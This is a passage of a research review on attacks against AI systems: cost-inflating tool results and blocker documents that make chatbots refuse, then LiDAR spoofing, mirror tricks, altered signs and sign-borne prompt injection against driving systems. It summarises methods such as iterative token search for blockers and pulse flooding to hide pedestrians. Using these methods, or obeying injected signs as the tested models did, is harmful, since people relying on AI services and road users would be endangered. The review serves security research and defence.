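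A tool can also raise costs by returning too much text. Agents usually keep earlier tool results in the model's input, and the AI company charges for them again at every call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input over *N* calls, where *P* is the length of the initial input and *T* the length of each tool result:

*N* × *P* + ½*N*(*N* − 1) × *T*

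If the initial input is 500 tokens and each result is 1,000, ten calls use 50,000 input tokens. They would use 14,000 if the model processed each result only once. Twenty calls use 200,000, so doubling the number of calls quadruples the total.

In 243 test sessions, total input reached up to 14,293 times that of the first call. This ratio overstates the attack's effect, because input also builds up over an honest session. When attacked and honest sessions both lasted four turns, the simplest attack raised costs by 25 per cent with one AI provider and 31 per cent with another. The large losses came from sessions that the attacker kept going. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive honest one, which was on a different task.

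### False alarms and blocker documents

An attacker can also silence a chatbot without making it do extra work. Many chatbots have a safety filter, often a second language model that labels each request safe or unsafe. Attackers usually try to get unsafe requests past this filter, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short texts that make it block safe requests.

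Researchers started with an unsafe request and repeatedly swapped or deleted words, keeping changes that made the text shorter and less obviously harmful but still set off a safety filter. Adding the resulting text, about 30 characters long, to the end of safe requests made Llama Guard 3, a filter that anyone can download, block more than 97 per cent of them. When the researchers could only query the filter, it blocked about 85 per cent. The same method blocked fewer than 16 per cent of requests to GPT-4o.

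The attacker has to add the text to other people's requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest using a software flaw or a phishing message to alter a template saved in the user's software. That is a lot of access for an attacker who only wants to block requests. If the shop's filter also checks retrieved documents, planting the text in a review would be easier, but they didn't test this. The attack was also weaker on long requests, so it may work less well when the input contains several documents.

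An attacker can use blocker documents without access to the user's software. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) planted a single document that made a retrieval system decline to answer one chosen question. The first part of the document was designed to match the question, as in *PoisonedRAG*. To write the second part, they started with a row of exclamation marks and replaced one token at a time, keeping the changes that brought the system's answer closer to a refusal.

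They tried this on 100 questions from each of two collections, which held 2.6 million and 8.8 million documents. The software fetched the blocker for over 97 per cent of the target questions and for no other question in the test. Depending on the model and setup, the blocker stopped the system from answering 28 to 73 per cent of the questions it had answered before. The operator may not notice, because chatbots often say that they lack information and a refusal contains no false claim to check.

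However, the search averaged 160 rounds with 32 new versions in each, so an attacker would have to edit the document and query the system about 5,000 times. A shop that moderates its reviews would probably notice the repeated edits. The attacker could practise on a copy of the system, but blockers made for one of the main test models worked on another at most 19 per cent of the time. A plain instruction to refuse needs no search and succeeded up to 90 per cent of the time, but only on models that obey instructions in documents.

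Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to block. Training a model to refuse more readily may therefore make this attack easier. Their main tests used small models that are now old, and the few trials on larger ones are inconclusive. Blockers written specifically for GPT-4o stopped one answer out of ten.

### What limits cost legitimate users

The obvious defence is a limit on tokens, time or money. Shumailov and colleagues recommend planning for the most resource-intensive acceptable input instead of the average one, and stopping anything that exceeds it. Such limits cap the bill, but they can also help the attacker, since a request that reaches its limit may end without an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack still succeeded against most models under tight limits on tokens and tool calls, because it used up whatever allowance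 remained.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a set of four limits on input size, input growth between calls, the number of tool calls and total spending. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed. Because recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, they also constructed seven sessions designed to stay just below particular limits. The most expensive of these cost 10.5 cents before the limits stopped it.

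A fixed cap on consecutive tool calls, one of the simplest limits, interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. A cap that depended on how fast the input was growing interrupted none of them, although the spending limit still stopped seven.

In another test, agents with a fixed budget of 10 cents completed 13 of 24 tasks. Nine other tasks ran out of money after nine of their ten steps, so the user had paid for most of the work but got no result. When the budget could rise to 16 cents as separate software confirmed progress, agents completed 22 of the 24. The larger budget may explain the whole improvement, so the test doesn't show that checking progress helps.

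Shortening old tool results is less disruptive than stopping the task. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other when the software summarised those results, but only 2 when it deleted them. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full text cost 21 to 36 per cent more than summarising or deleting it.

Decoy problems are hard to remove without damaging the useful text around them. When Kumar and colleagues had a model filter out irrelevant text, it removed decoys written to fit the article, but accuracy fell from 60 to 30 per cent. Rewording the text shortened the model's reasoning, but accuracy was 40 to 50 per cent. These figures are rough, since the attack apparently raised accuracy to 100 per cent when no defence was used.

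Zhang, Xia and colleagues audited the code of 95 public projects for connecting agents to tools and found a relevant limit in only 17, of which just one limited cost. Most agents may still have limits, because the software that runs the agent can impose them too. The maintainers of one widely used toolkit told the researchers that this software should limit what goes back into the model.

### Why a slow request need not slow down a large service

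Most of these experiments measured how many resources the attacked request used or how long it took. Whether other users notice depends on how the service shares its hardware. If it processes requests in fixed batches, everyone in a batch waits for the longest request to finish. Modern services often use continuous batching, in which a new request starts as soon as another finishes.

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a single graphics processor that handled 16 requests at a time. Even when 50 to 75 per cent of the requests were hostile, other users waited only about 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for the first token of their answers, and later tokens arrived about 7 per cent more slowly. The hypothetical table above is therefore a better guide to the shop's bill than to its customers' waiting times, at least while the hardware has spare capacity.

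This protection weakens when memory runs out. The hardware stores working data for every unfinished request, and once its memory is full, new requests must wait. Zhou and colleagues' tool loops filled up to 74 per cent of this memory and roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machine. Wang and colleagues' attack on this memory made the wait for a first token up to 742 times longer.

Those tests ran on one machine, whereas a large service has many and can send new requests to the less busy ones. An attacker would have to fill the memory of many machines at once, and none of these experiments attempted that. Limits on queries per account would also slow the searches for sponge examples and blocker documents. Such limits do much less against a decoy on a popular web page, because the requests come from thousands of honest users who each stay within their limits. The service may have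 enough spare capacity to keep everyone's answers quick, but its operator still pays for the extra tokens.

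## Laboratory and simulator attacks on driving systems

An attack on a robotaxi's sensors has to get through more stages than an attack on a chatbot. A single malicious instruction can make a chatbot email a stranger. For a false laser echo to make a car brake, the driving software must detect it as an object, track that object and then decide to brake for it, and the software can discard it at each stage. Many experiments test only whether the object is detected, so their success rates are weak evidence of what a car would do.

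### From the sensor to the brakes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and traced how an error travels from a sensor to a vehicle's behaviour. In a typical self-driving car, a detector labels the objects in each frame (one camera picture or LiDAR scan). Before the planner uses these detections, a tracker links them across frames and estimates how each object is moving.

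A mistake in one frame may change nothing, mainly because of the tracker. Suppose the robotaxi is approaching a parked van at 60 km/h and its LiDAR scans ten times a second, so the car moves 1.7 metres between scans. If an attack hides the van in a single scan, the tracker still has it from the previous ones. Assume that the tracker drops an object only after five misses in a row, and that the attack works on each scan independently with probability *p*. The chance of hiding the van in five given consecutive scans is then *p*^5, which is about 0.3 per cent for an attack that works on 32 per cent of scans and about 82 per cent for one that works on 96 per cent. Real trackers follow various rules and real failures tend to cluster, but an attack that works only occasionally is usually much weaker than its success rate suggests.

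Tracking can also help an attacker, because the tracker may fill the gaps when a false object flickers. Zhang, Luo and colleagues give the example of a ghost vehicle made with a laser. A stationary ghost must appear very close to the car to cause hard braking, but attackers struggle to place one within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR. A moving ghost can appear further away. The tracker gives it a speed, the prediction software extends its path across the car's own, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider a moving ghost more feasible, although the attacker has to keep it moving convincingly over many frames.

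### Altered signs and road markings

In the best-known camera attack, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. An image classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they tested. The experiment tested only the classifier, and its output did not control a car.

Later attacks often use light, which leaves nothing on the sign afterwards. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h when a round mirror reflected sunlight onto it. Another attack, GhostStripe, uses rapidly flickering lights. Because many cameras record a picture row by row, the lights produce stripes in the picture that people at the roadside cannot see. Other researchers made reflective patches that affect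 the camera only when a car's headlights shine on them at night.

Attackers can also target the road surface. In one study that Gupta and Passerone review, patterns resembling dirt on the road made a lane-centring system steer the vehicle to the left. This attack affects steering unusually directly, because such a system steers by the markings it detects. A more recent attack, AdvRoad, uses posters that make camera-based detectors report obstacles that don't exist. These posters blend into the road surface, whereas earlier ones looked unnatural. Its designers tested the attack physically and found that it worked across several detectors and scenes.

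### Adding and removing objects with a laser

LiDAR calculates the distance to an object as

*d* = *c* × Δ*t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and Δ*t* is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. A false echo that arrives 10 billionths of a second early puts a point 1.5 metres too close. To draw a convincing car, an attacker must know when the LiDAR will fire in each direction and time thousands of false echoes to match.

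Removing an object takes less precision. The attacker floods the LiDAR with pulses at a much higher rate than the sensor sends its own. The sensor then records random distances instead of the real ones, and the object can't be distinguished from noise.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested these attacks on nine LiDARs in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, presented at a security conference in 2024. Earlier research had relied almost entirely on one older model, the VLP-16. From up to 10 metres away, Sato's team could add more than 6,000 false points to its scans, about three times as many as a nearby car produces. But of the seven LiDARs on which they measured this attack, they could draw a shape of their choice only on the VLP-16.

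Newer LiDARs have two features that make spoofing harder. With timing randomisation, the LiDAR fires at slightly irregular intervals, so an attacker can't predict the next pulse. With pulse fingerprinting, it sends pulses in pairs with a particular gap and rejects echoes that lack this gap. Manufacturers added both to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and security was a side benefit.

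Timing randomisation worked fairly well against ghost cars, cutting the attack's average success rate across five detectors from 80–100 per cent to 16–34 per cent. However, when the researchers trained one of these detectors on each of two other public datasets, the resulting versions still reported the ghost in 90 and 100 per cent of cases. These versions could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made them good at spotting half-hidden cars and harder to blind, but also led them to report cars in scattered noise.

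Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested how removal attacks affect driving as well as detection. They connected Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, to a simulator and had it drive at 40 km/h towards a parked car. The simulated attack began when the vehicle came within a set distance of it. The table gives the number of collisions in ten runs.

| LiDAR | Protection | Attack from 10 m | Attack from 15 m | Attack from 18 to 20 m |
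|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | None | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Helios | Timing randomisation | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 10 metres, the vehicle had presumably already detected the parked car and begun to brake. Timing randomisation made no real difference, because a flood of pulses doesn't need to be synchronised. With the XT32, the attack hid the parked car from the detector in up to 32 per cent of cases but never caused a collision, probably because the tracker kept following the car between detections. In one run with the Helios, the detector found the parked car in the last two seconds, but too briefly to prevent the crash.

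### A real car at 60 km/h

Those collisions were simulated. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested a laser attack on a private test road, using a car driven by a person. They aimed to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane from the LiDAR on the car's roof. An infrared camera found the LiDAR as the car approached, and a motor kept the laser pointed at it from about 110 metres away.

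At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds. The LiDAR in this test was a newer model with timing randomisation.

The researchers also designed an attack that uses some knowledge of the LiDAR's scanning pattern to get around pulse fingerprinting. In a stationary test, it hid a real car from an XT32 with a 98 per cent success rate over 15 seconds. The XT32 is the model that had no collisions in the simulator, so its protection depended on the attacker not adapting to it.

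The evidence from the road is weaker. Against another LiDAR with fingerprinting, the adapted attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time at 60 km/h when the pedestrian was more than 40 metres away, but only 50 per cent of the time at 20 to 30 metres. At that shorter distance, the detector missed the pedestrian in 51 per cent of cases even without an attack. If every missed detection counted as a success, the attack had no measurable effect there.

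Finally, they attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car at 5 km/h. In a separate test, a ghost wall brought the vehicle to a stop from 15 km/h and kept it there for as long as the attack lasted. Both count as system-level successes, the first as corruption and the second as interruption. But this vehicle had an older LiDAR without either protection, and no software was driving in the 60 km/h tests, so the case for a high-speed crash rests on combining two experiments.

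Manufacturers can't simply make fingerprints more complex, because extra pulses need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think a car could easily recognise the random patch that a flood of pulses leaves in its scan. Deciding what the car should do next is harder, since even slowing down partly helps an attacker who wants to disrupt traffic. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) proposes rebuilding the hidden scene from the full waveform of the returning light, since the finished scan contains little except noise.

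### Mirrors

A mirror can add or remove objects without a laser, a power supply or any timing. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested this with ordinary flat mirrors that cost about US$60 in total. When a pulse hits a mirror, bounces to another object and returns the same way, the LiDAR assumes that it travelled in a straight line. It therefore records the distance

*d* = *d*(LiDAR to mirror) + *d*(mirror to object)

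in the direction of the mirror. If the mirror is 10 metres from the car and reflects a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR records a wall 15 metres away, where there may be only open road. The reflected object can even be the side of the car itself.

To hide an object, the attacker puts a mirror in front of it and tilts the mirror towards the sky or the ground. The mirror deflects the lidar pulses before they reach the object, so none come back from it. Yahia and colleagues used a mirror of about 60 by 40 centimetres to hide a traffic cone, and built a larger panel from 30-centimetre tiles to create phantom obstacles.

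They then tested the effect on a real vehicle running Autoware. The false points led to false detections and corrupted the vehicle's record of free space, and the vehicle made emergency stops. Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting should offer no protection, because the echoes are the car's own pulses. But a mirror works only on a car that passes at a suitable position and angle. The attacker has to know the road and roughly where the LiDAR sits, and can't adjust a mirror from a distance as easily as a laser.

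### Moving the car on its map

An attacker can also leave every nearby car and pedestrian visible and make the robotaxi wrong about its own position. To find that position, the software looks for the rotation *R* and shift *t* that best align the current scan with a map or an earlier scan:

minimise Σ *w*ᵢ ‖*R p*ᵢ + *t* − *q*ᵢ‖²

Here *p*ᵢ is a point in the scan, *q*ᵢ is its match, and *w*ᵢ is the software's confidence in the match. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a sideways error of only 0.85 metres is enough to put the wheels of a 1.8-metre-wide car on the line.

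In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the matches that contribute most to the alignment and hid the objects that produced them. For the physical test, they covered objects with material that absorbs near-infrared light and returns no usable echo. Three alignment models became less accurate, and hiding a few regions made Autoware's estimate of its position drift. The attacker needs to know the car's route and have a copy of its positioning software, which is realistic for an open-source system but much less so for a robotaxi company's private one.

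Lasers can cause the same kind of error. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) scores places by how easily false points could disturb the alignment, and reports the first real-world attack on the positioning of a LiDAR-equipped robot over a long journey. Such attacks often fail in cities and inside buildings, where many distinctive features help the software to recover. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) got better results in such places by changing the false pattern over time. They also propose a defence that compares the LiDAR's estimate with readings from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own motion. In their tests it detected the attacks and reduced the drift. It has a good chance of working more generally, because a laser aimed at the LiDAR doesn't affect an inertial sensor.

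### Signs that give orders

Some experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The model might process a camera image of the road, reason about the pedestrians in it and output "stop", which other software turns into braking. Because the model can also read text in the image, a sign in the camera's view can work as an indirect prompt injection, just as text on a web page can for a chatbot.

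In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for the sign wording and colours most likely to change a model's command. They chose each sign to work on several pictures of a scene, because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture. The table shows how often two models gave the answer the attacker wanted. The figures for the simulated and recorded scenes come from pictures not used to design the signs.

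| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a particular police car from the air | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Small robot vehicle, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

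InternVL often made the wrong choice even when no sign was present, so the attack's effect on it is smaller than the last column suggests. The researchers used the robot vehicle's camera to photograph the scene under varied conditions. Those rates are a better measure of the model's commands than of actual crashes.

The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.3 per cent for poor words in optimised colours. Combining well-chosen words with optimised colours raised the success rate to 72.8 per cent. In one case GPT-4o recognised that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. In a simulator where the drone acted on the model's answers, a sign diverted it to a roof covered in debris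 in 92 per cent of runs. Without the sign, it always chose the clear roof.

Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's task and standing instructions. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who knows only public details, such as the system's name, and not what the user has asked. They tested ten models in simulators and six on a camera-equipped ground vehicle, where the attacks' overall success rate for navigation was 80 to 98 per cent.

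These rates fell sharply with distance. The success rate against GPT-4o dropped from 93 per cent at 1 metre to 36 per cent at 5 metres, a distance that a car at 60 km/h covers in 0.3 seconds. A larger sign would work from further away but be more conspicuous. Blurred pictures from a vehicle on rough grass reduced the success rate against GPT-4o to 30 per cent. The scoring was also generous, since an attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen word appeared anywhere in the model's response. An attack could therefore have counted as successful even if the model quoted the sign and refused to follow it.

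A car can't solve the problem by ignoring all text. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that an instruction to turn right may direct traffic around a roadblock, belong to a car park or lead a vehicle off a cliff. A system can err by obeying a misleading sign or by disregarding a useful one, and none of the seven models they tested balanced these errors reliably. Six existing defences made the models miss too many useful signs.

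The paper's defence separates describing the scene from making the decision, and uses additional models to assess whether a sign should be trusted. It preserved more than 95 per cent of useful cues and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3 per cent. The two main sets of test cases involved image editing and household tasks, so these good results are weak evidence about traffic.

It is unclear how many vehicles on the road are exposed to this kind of attack. Ling and colleagues write that such models are still too slow for safety-critical control, and that driving systems mostly use them to describe scenes and answer questions. Chang and colleagues write that autonomous driving is adopting them rapidly. Both are background remarks rather than findings from surveys of vehicles in service. If the model only describes the road, a hostile sign produces a wrong description, but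 conventional software still decides whether to brake. The risk grows as developers give the model's output more influence over the driving plan.

### Whether several sensors protect the car

Combining data from several sensors, known as sensor fusion, makes many of these attacks harder, but the benefit depends on how the car resolves disagreements between the sensors.

Suppose an attacker can fool the camera in 30 per cent of attempts and the LiDAR in 30 per cent, independently. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, the attacker must fool both to hide a real obstacle, which works 9 per cent of the time, but only one to create a false obstacle, which works 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, hiding one works 51 per cent of the time and creating one works 9 per cent. Braking on either sensor's detection therefore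 protects against collisions but makes the car easier to stop. Real systems weigh evidence in more complicated ways, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues treat a sensor attack as passing this stage only if the false data dominates the combined result.

Attackers can also target sensor fusion, which combines data from different sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies and found that few examined fusion, although carmakers rely on it for safety. One exception, the frustum attack, keeps false LiDAR points consistent with the camera image so that the sensors appear to agree. Gupta and Passerone report that its designers tested it on five models that combine cameras and LiDAR. Khan and colleagues simulated their own attack, which used an infrared laser against the camera and false echoes against the LiDAR, and produced phantom objects with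 high confidence. A simulation can show that the fusion software would accept matching false data, but not that someone at the roadside could keep both attacks aligned on a moving car.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues call fusion "far from being sufficient as a defense" and cite their Autoware crash as evidence that self-driving vehicles depend heavily on LiDAR. But that vehicle used LiDAR to detect obstacles, so the crash is weak evidence about cars that check LiDAR against cameras and radar. Their stronger argument is that adding more LiDARs may not help, because manufacturers avoid overlapping scans that would interfere with each other, so often only one LiDAR covers each area. The best protection probably comes from sensors that an attacker can't reach by the same means, as in Nagata and colleagues' inertial check.

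### What simulators and scale models leave out

A simulator can reproduce only the effects that its designers put into it. In the simulated Apollo collisions, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues removed LiDAR points according to a mathematical model instead of firing a laser at the driving system. The model is based on measurements of real LiDARs and assumes that the attacker keeps the laser on target. The later road tests support that assumption for a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height. The equipment aimed only from side to side, so a hill or a bumpy surface could have made it lose the target.

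Tests on small robots introduce different errors. The robots move slowly, which gives the model several chances to read a sign, and a sheet of paper can fill much of the picture when the camera is close. In Ling and colleagues' physical tests, a remote server processed the pictures and sent back commands, which caused a delay that matters less for a small robot than for a car in traffic. But slow tests can make an attack look less dangerous than it is. A vehicle that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there will just stop if it is travelling at 15 km/h on an empty road, but on a motorway it may cause a collision behind it.

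Khan and colleagues also criticise the field for testing attacks over short periods. A few seconds of missed detections don't show whether a car would later recover, pull over or call for help. The main limitation is that researchers rarely have access to a robotaxi company's software. Apollo and Autoware are useful because anyone can inspect them, but a commercial service may have extra sensors, undisclosed checks and remote staff. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, they warned companies that use LiDAR.

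## Tests on cars sold to the public

Researchers can rent an ordinary car and put an altered sign in front of it. They can't see the car's software, so they often have to guess why an attack worked or failed. Most of these tests concern driver assistance, which warns the driver or controls some of the steering and speed while the driver remains responsible.

### Early tests on Teslas

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes three attacks on Tesla's driver-assistance system. Stickers on the road misled its lane recognition, and the car steered into the oncoming lane. A specially made image switched on the windscreen wipers. The researchers also steered a Model S with a wireless gamepad after breaking into its software by conventional hacking.

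Tesla replied that it had fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad attack before Tencent reported it, and that the stickers were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can always take over. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* reported that experts also considered the sticker attack outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. But the stickers changed a real car's path, which few sign attacks have done. Tencent's summary gives no success rate, so the attack's reliability is unclear.

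McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports tests on two 2016 Teslas, which used a camera system from Mobileye. The security company's researchers designed stickers that fooled their own webcam classifier, then tried them on the cars. They kept removing stickers until only a short strip of black tape remained, and the cars still read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. In one test, the cruise control began to accelerate the car towards 85 mph before the driver braked. The car accelerated only if the driver switched on the cruise control in a particular way.

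McAfee also tried the attack on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, where it failed in very limited testing. Newer Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to recognise signs at all. Fortune (2020) quoted McAfee's Steve Povolny as saying that a real attack was improbable "until we have truly autonomous vehicles".

Both reassurances have weakened. Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature uses sign recognition to stop at stop signs and keep to speed limits, according to *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025).

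### Hiding signs from four recent cars

Tencent and McAfee each tested one make of car. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large set of sign attacks on commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They borrowed or rented four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Under an agreement with the makers, they named five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but not which four they had tested. Readers can therefore see that cars differ but cannot rank the brands.

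The researchers put stickers on genuine signs to stop the cars from recognising them, a technique called a hiding attack. They used three published methods (RP₂, SIB and FTE) that had already worked outdoors on models other than the ones they were designed for. Because the cars' software was secret, the researchers designed each attack on two publicly available detectors, which gave six versions for each type of sign.

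The researchers drove each car past each stickered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign after the car passed it, which is when the driver needs each one. Without stickers, the cars displayed every sign they were designed to recognise.

| Car | Successful attacks on a stop sign | Successful attacks on a 25 mph sign | Remembers a sign that has disappeared |
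|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Not supported | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Not supported | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked on all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The average success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent when the methods' inventors tested them on unfamiliar models. FTE had the highest published success rate, 89.8 per cent, and its inventors had reported success against a commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations.

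An attacker would struggle to predict which stickers will work. RP₂ fooled C2 only when the researchers designed it on one of the two detectors, and SIB did so only when they used the other. But an attacker who finds a working combination may have a very reliable attack, even though the average success rate is only 6.67 per cent.

Three runs are too few to measure any one combination well. A sticker that works on 60 per cent of passes would fail three times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. But all 84 runs failed, so it is unlikely that many of the 28 combinations had a high success rate. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because the originals were not public, but poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures. Against the original target models, the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the published ones, or better.

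The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous, because they counted all sales of the five candidate brands but tested at most one model from each.

### How a car remembers signs

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. The researchers call this spatial memorization, because the car drops the sign from memory only when it passes the sign's detected location. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds.

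Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack must work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. It makes a false sign easier to plant, because the car only has to detect it once. To calculate the effect, the researchers divide the approach to the sign into *m* moments:

*m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*)

Here *d* is the distance at which the car normally starts to detect the sign, *v* is the car's speed, and *t* is the shortest time it needs to store a sign. Researchers usually measure an attack separately in *n* bands of distance. If *h*(*i*) is the success rate for hiding a sign in band *i*, and *a*(*i*) is the rate at which a false sign fools the detector there, the chances of success over the whole approach are

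hiding: Π over *i* of *h*(*i*)^(*m*/*n*)

false sign: 1 − Π over *i* of (1 − *a*(*i*))^(*m*/*n*)

The symbol Π means that the terms are multiplied together. If the success rate is the same number *x* in every band, the formulas reduce to *x*^*m* and 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*. For ten moments, an attack that hides a sign 90 per cent of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

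and a false sign that the car detects only 10 per cent of the time at each moment still registers with probability

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The paper's simplified example has two to five moments, not ten, and assumes that a car needs one second to store a sign. With five moments, the two results are 59 and 41 per cent. A car may need less time, since one second was the shortest display the researchers tried. At 25 mph, a car that detects a sign from 30 metres would have ten moments if it needed about 0.27 seconds to store the sign.

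The formulas also treat the moments as independent, which is doubtful. In the car tests, each attack gave the same result on all three runs, so a sticker that fools a particular car once may well keep fooling it. If the moments were perfectly correlated, the chances over the whole approach would stay at 90 and 10 per cent. The true values probably lie between these and the results for independent moments.

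Even so, the formulas show a weakness in averaging a hiding attack's success rate over all distances, as researchers usually do. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of the three stop-sign attacks, using the detectors each was designed to fool.

| Attack | Average success rate over all distances | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
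| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ hid the sign almost every time at 20 to 30 metres but only 10 per cent of the time at 5 to 10 metres, where a car with this kind of memory would probably detect and store it. False signs worked better at close range than at a distance. Against six detectors it was not designed for, SIB had an estimated success rate of 64.2 per cent for false signs and 12.4 per cent for hiding signs.

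It is less clear whether memory explains why the attacks failed on the real cars. C1 resisted every attack without such memory, and C2, the only car the stickers fooled, has it. The attacks may have failed on C1 because its detector differs from the public ones. Four cars are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a potential major factor.

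The slow speed of the tests probably also made it harder to hide the sign. At 5 mph a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, and at 25 mph it takes 2.7 seconds. If each moment lasts one second, then under the formula a sticker that works 90 per cent of the time has a 24 per cent chance of hiding the sign throughout the slow approach and a 75 per cent chance at the higher speed. The hiding attacks might therefore succeed more often on a normal road than on the roof.

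### False signs and night-time patches

Later researchers tried false signs on two other cars, a test Wang and colleagues did not run on the four. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like advertisements or street art but register as traffic signs. They drove two production cars from unnamed leading brands past the pictures ten times in each test. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" sign 97 per cent of the time. The researchers cleared each car's memory between runs so that one success couldn't carry over to the next run.

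This result fits the prediction that making a car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one from it, although the pictures, cars and signs all differed from those in the earlier tests. People were much harder to fool than the cars. Of 121 survey participants, only 21 per cent thought the pictures showed a real sign. But only 41 per cent thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so a passer-by might find it odd.

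Ma and colleagues checked only what the cars displayed. They used a simulator to test whether a false sign could stop a car, and a false stop sign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. With a false speed limit, a car that only displays the limit would show its driver a wrong number, but a car that obeys it might brake suddenly on a motorway.

Tsuruoka and colleagues developed the headlight-activated reflective patches mentioned earlier, which succeeded at least 60 per cent of the time against the sign recognition of a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan E-Note. By day the patches match the colour of the sign, and survey respondents rated the altered signs almost as natural as ordinary ones. As a defence, the researchers propose putting polarising filters on the camera and the light source. This stopped at least 75 per cent of attacks that used one common type of reflective material,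 but existing cars would need new parts.

An attacker may not need to leave anything at the roadside. *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera* (2021) describes how a sign projected from a drone made a driver-warning system issue a false notification.

These results make it hard to argue that finished products are generally safe from sign attacks. However, Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, co-wrote the studies of the four cars, the false signs and the reflective patches, so tests by independent groups would strengthen the evidence.

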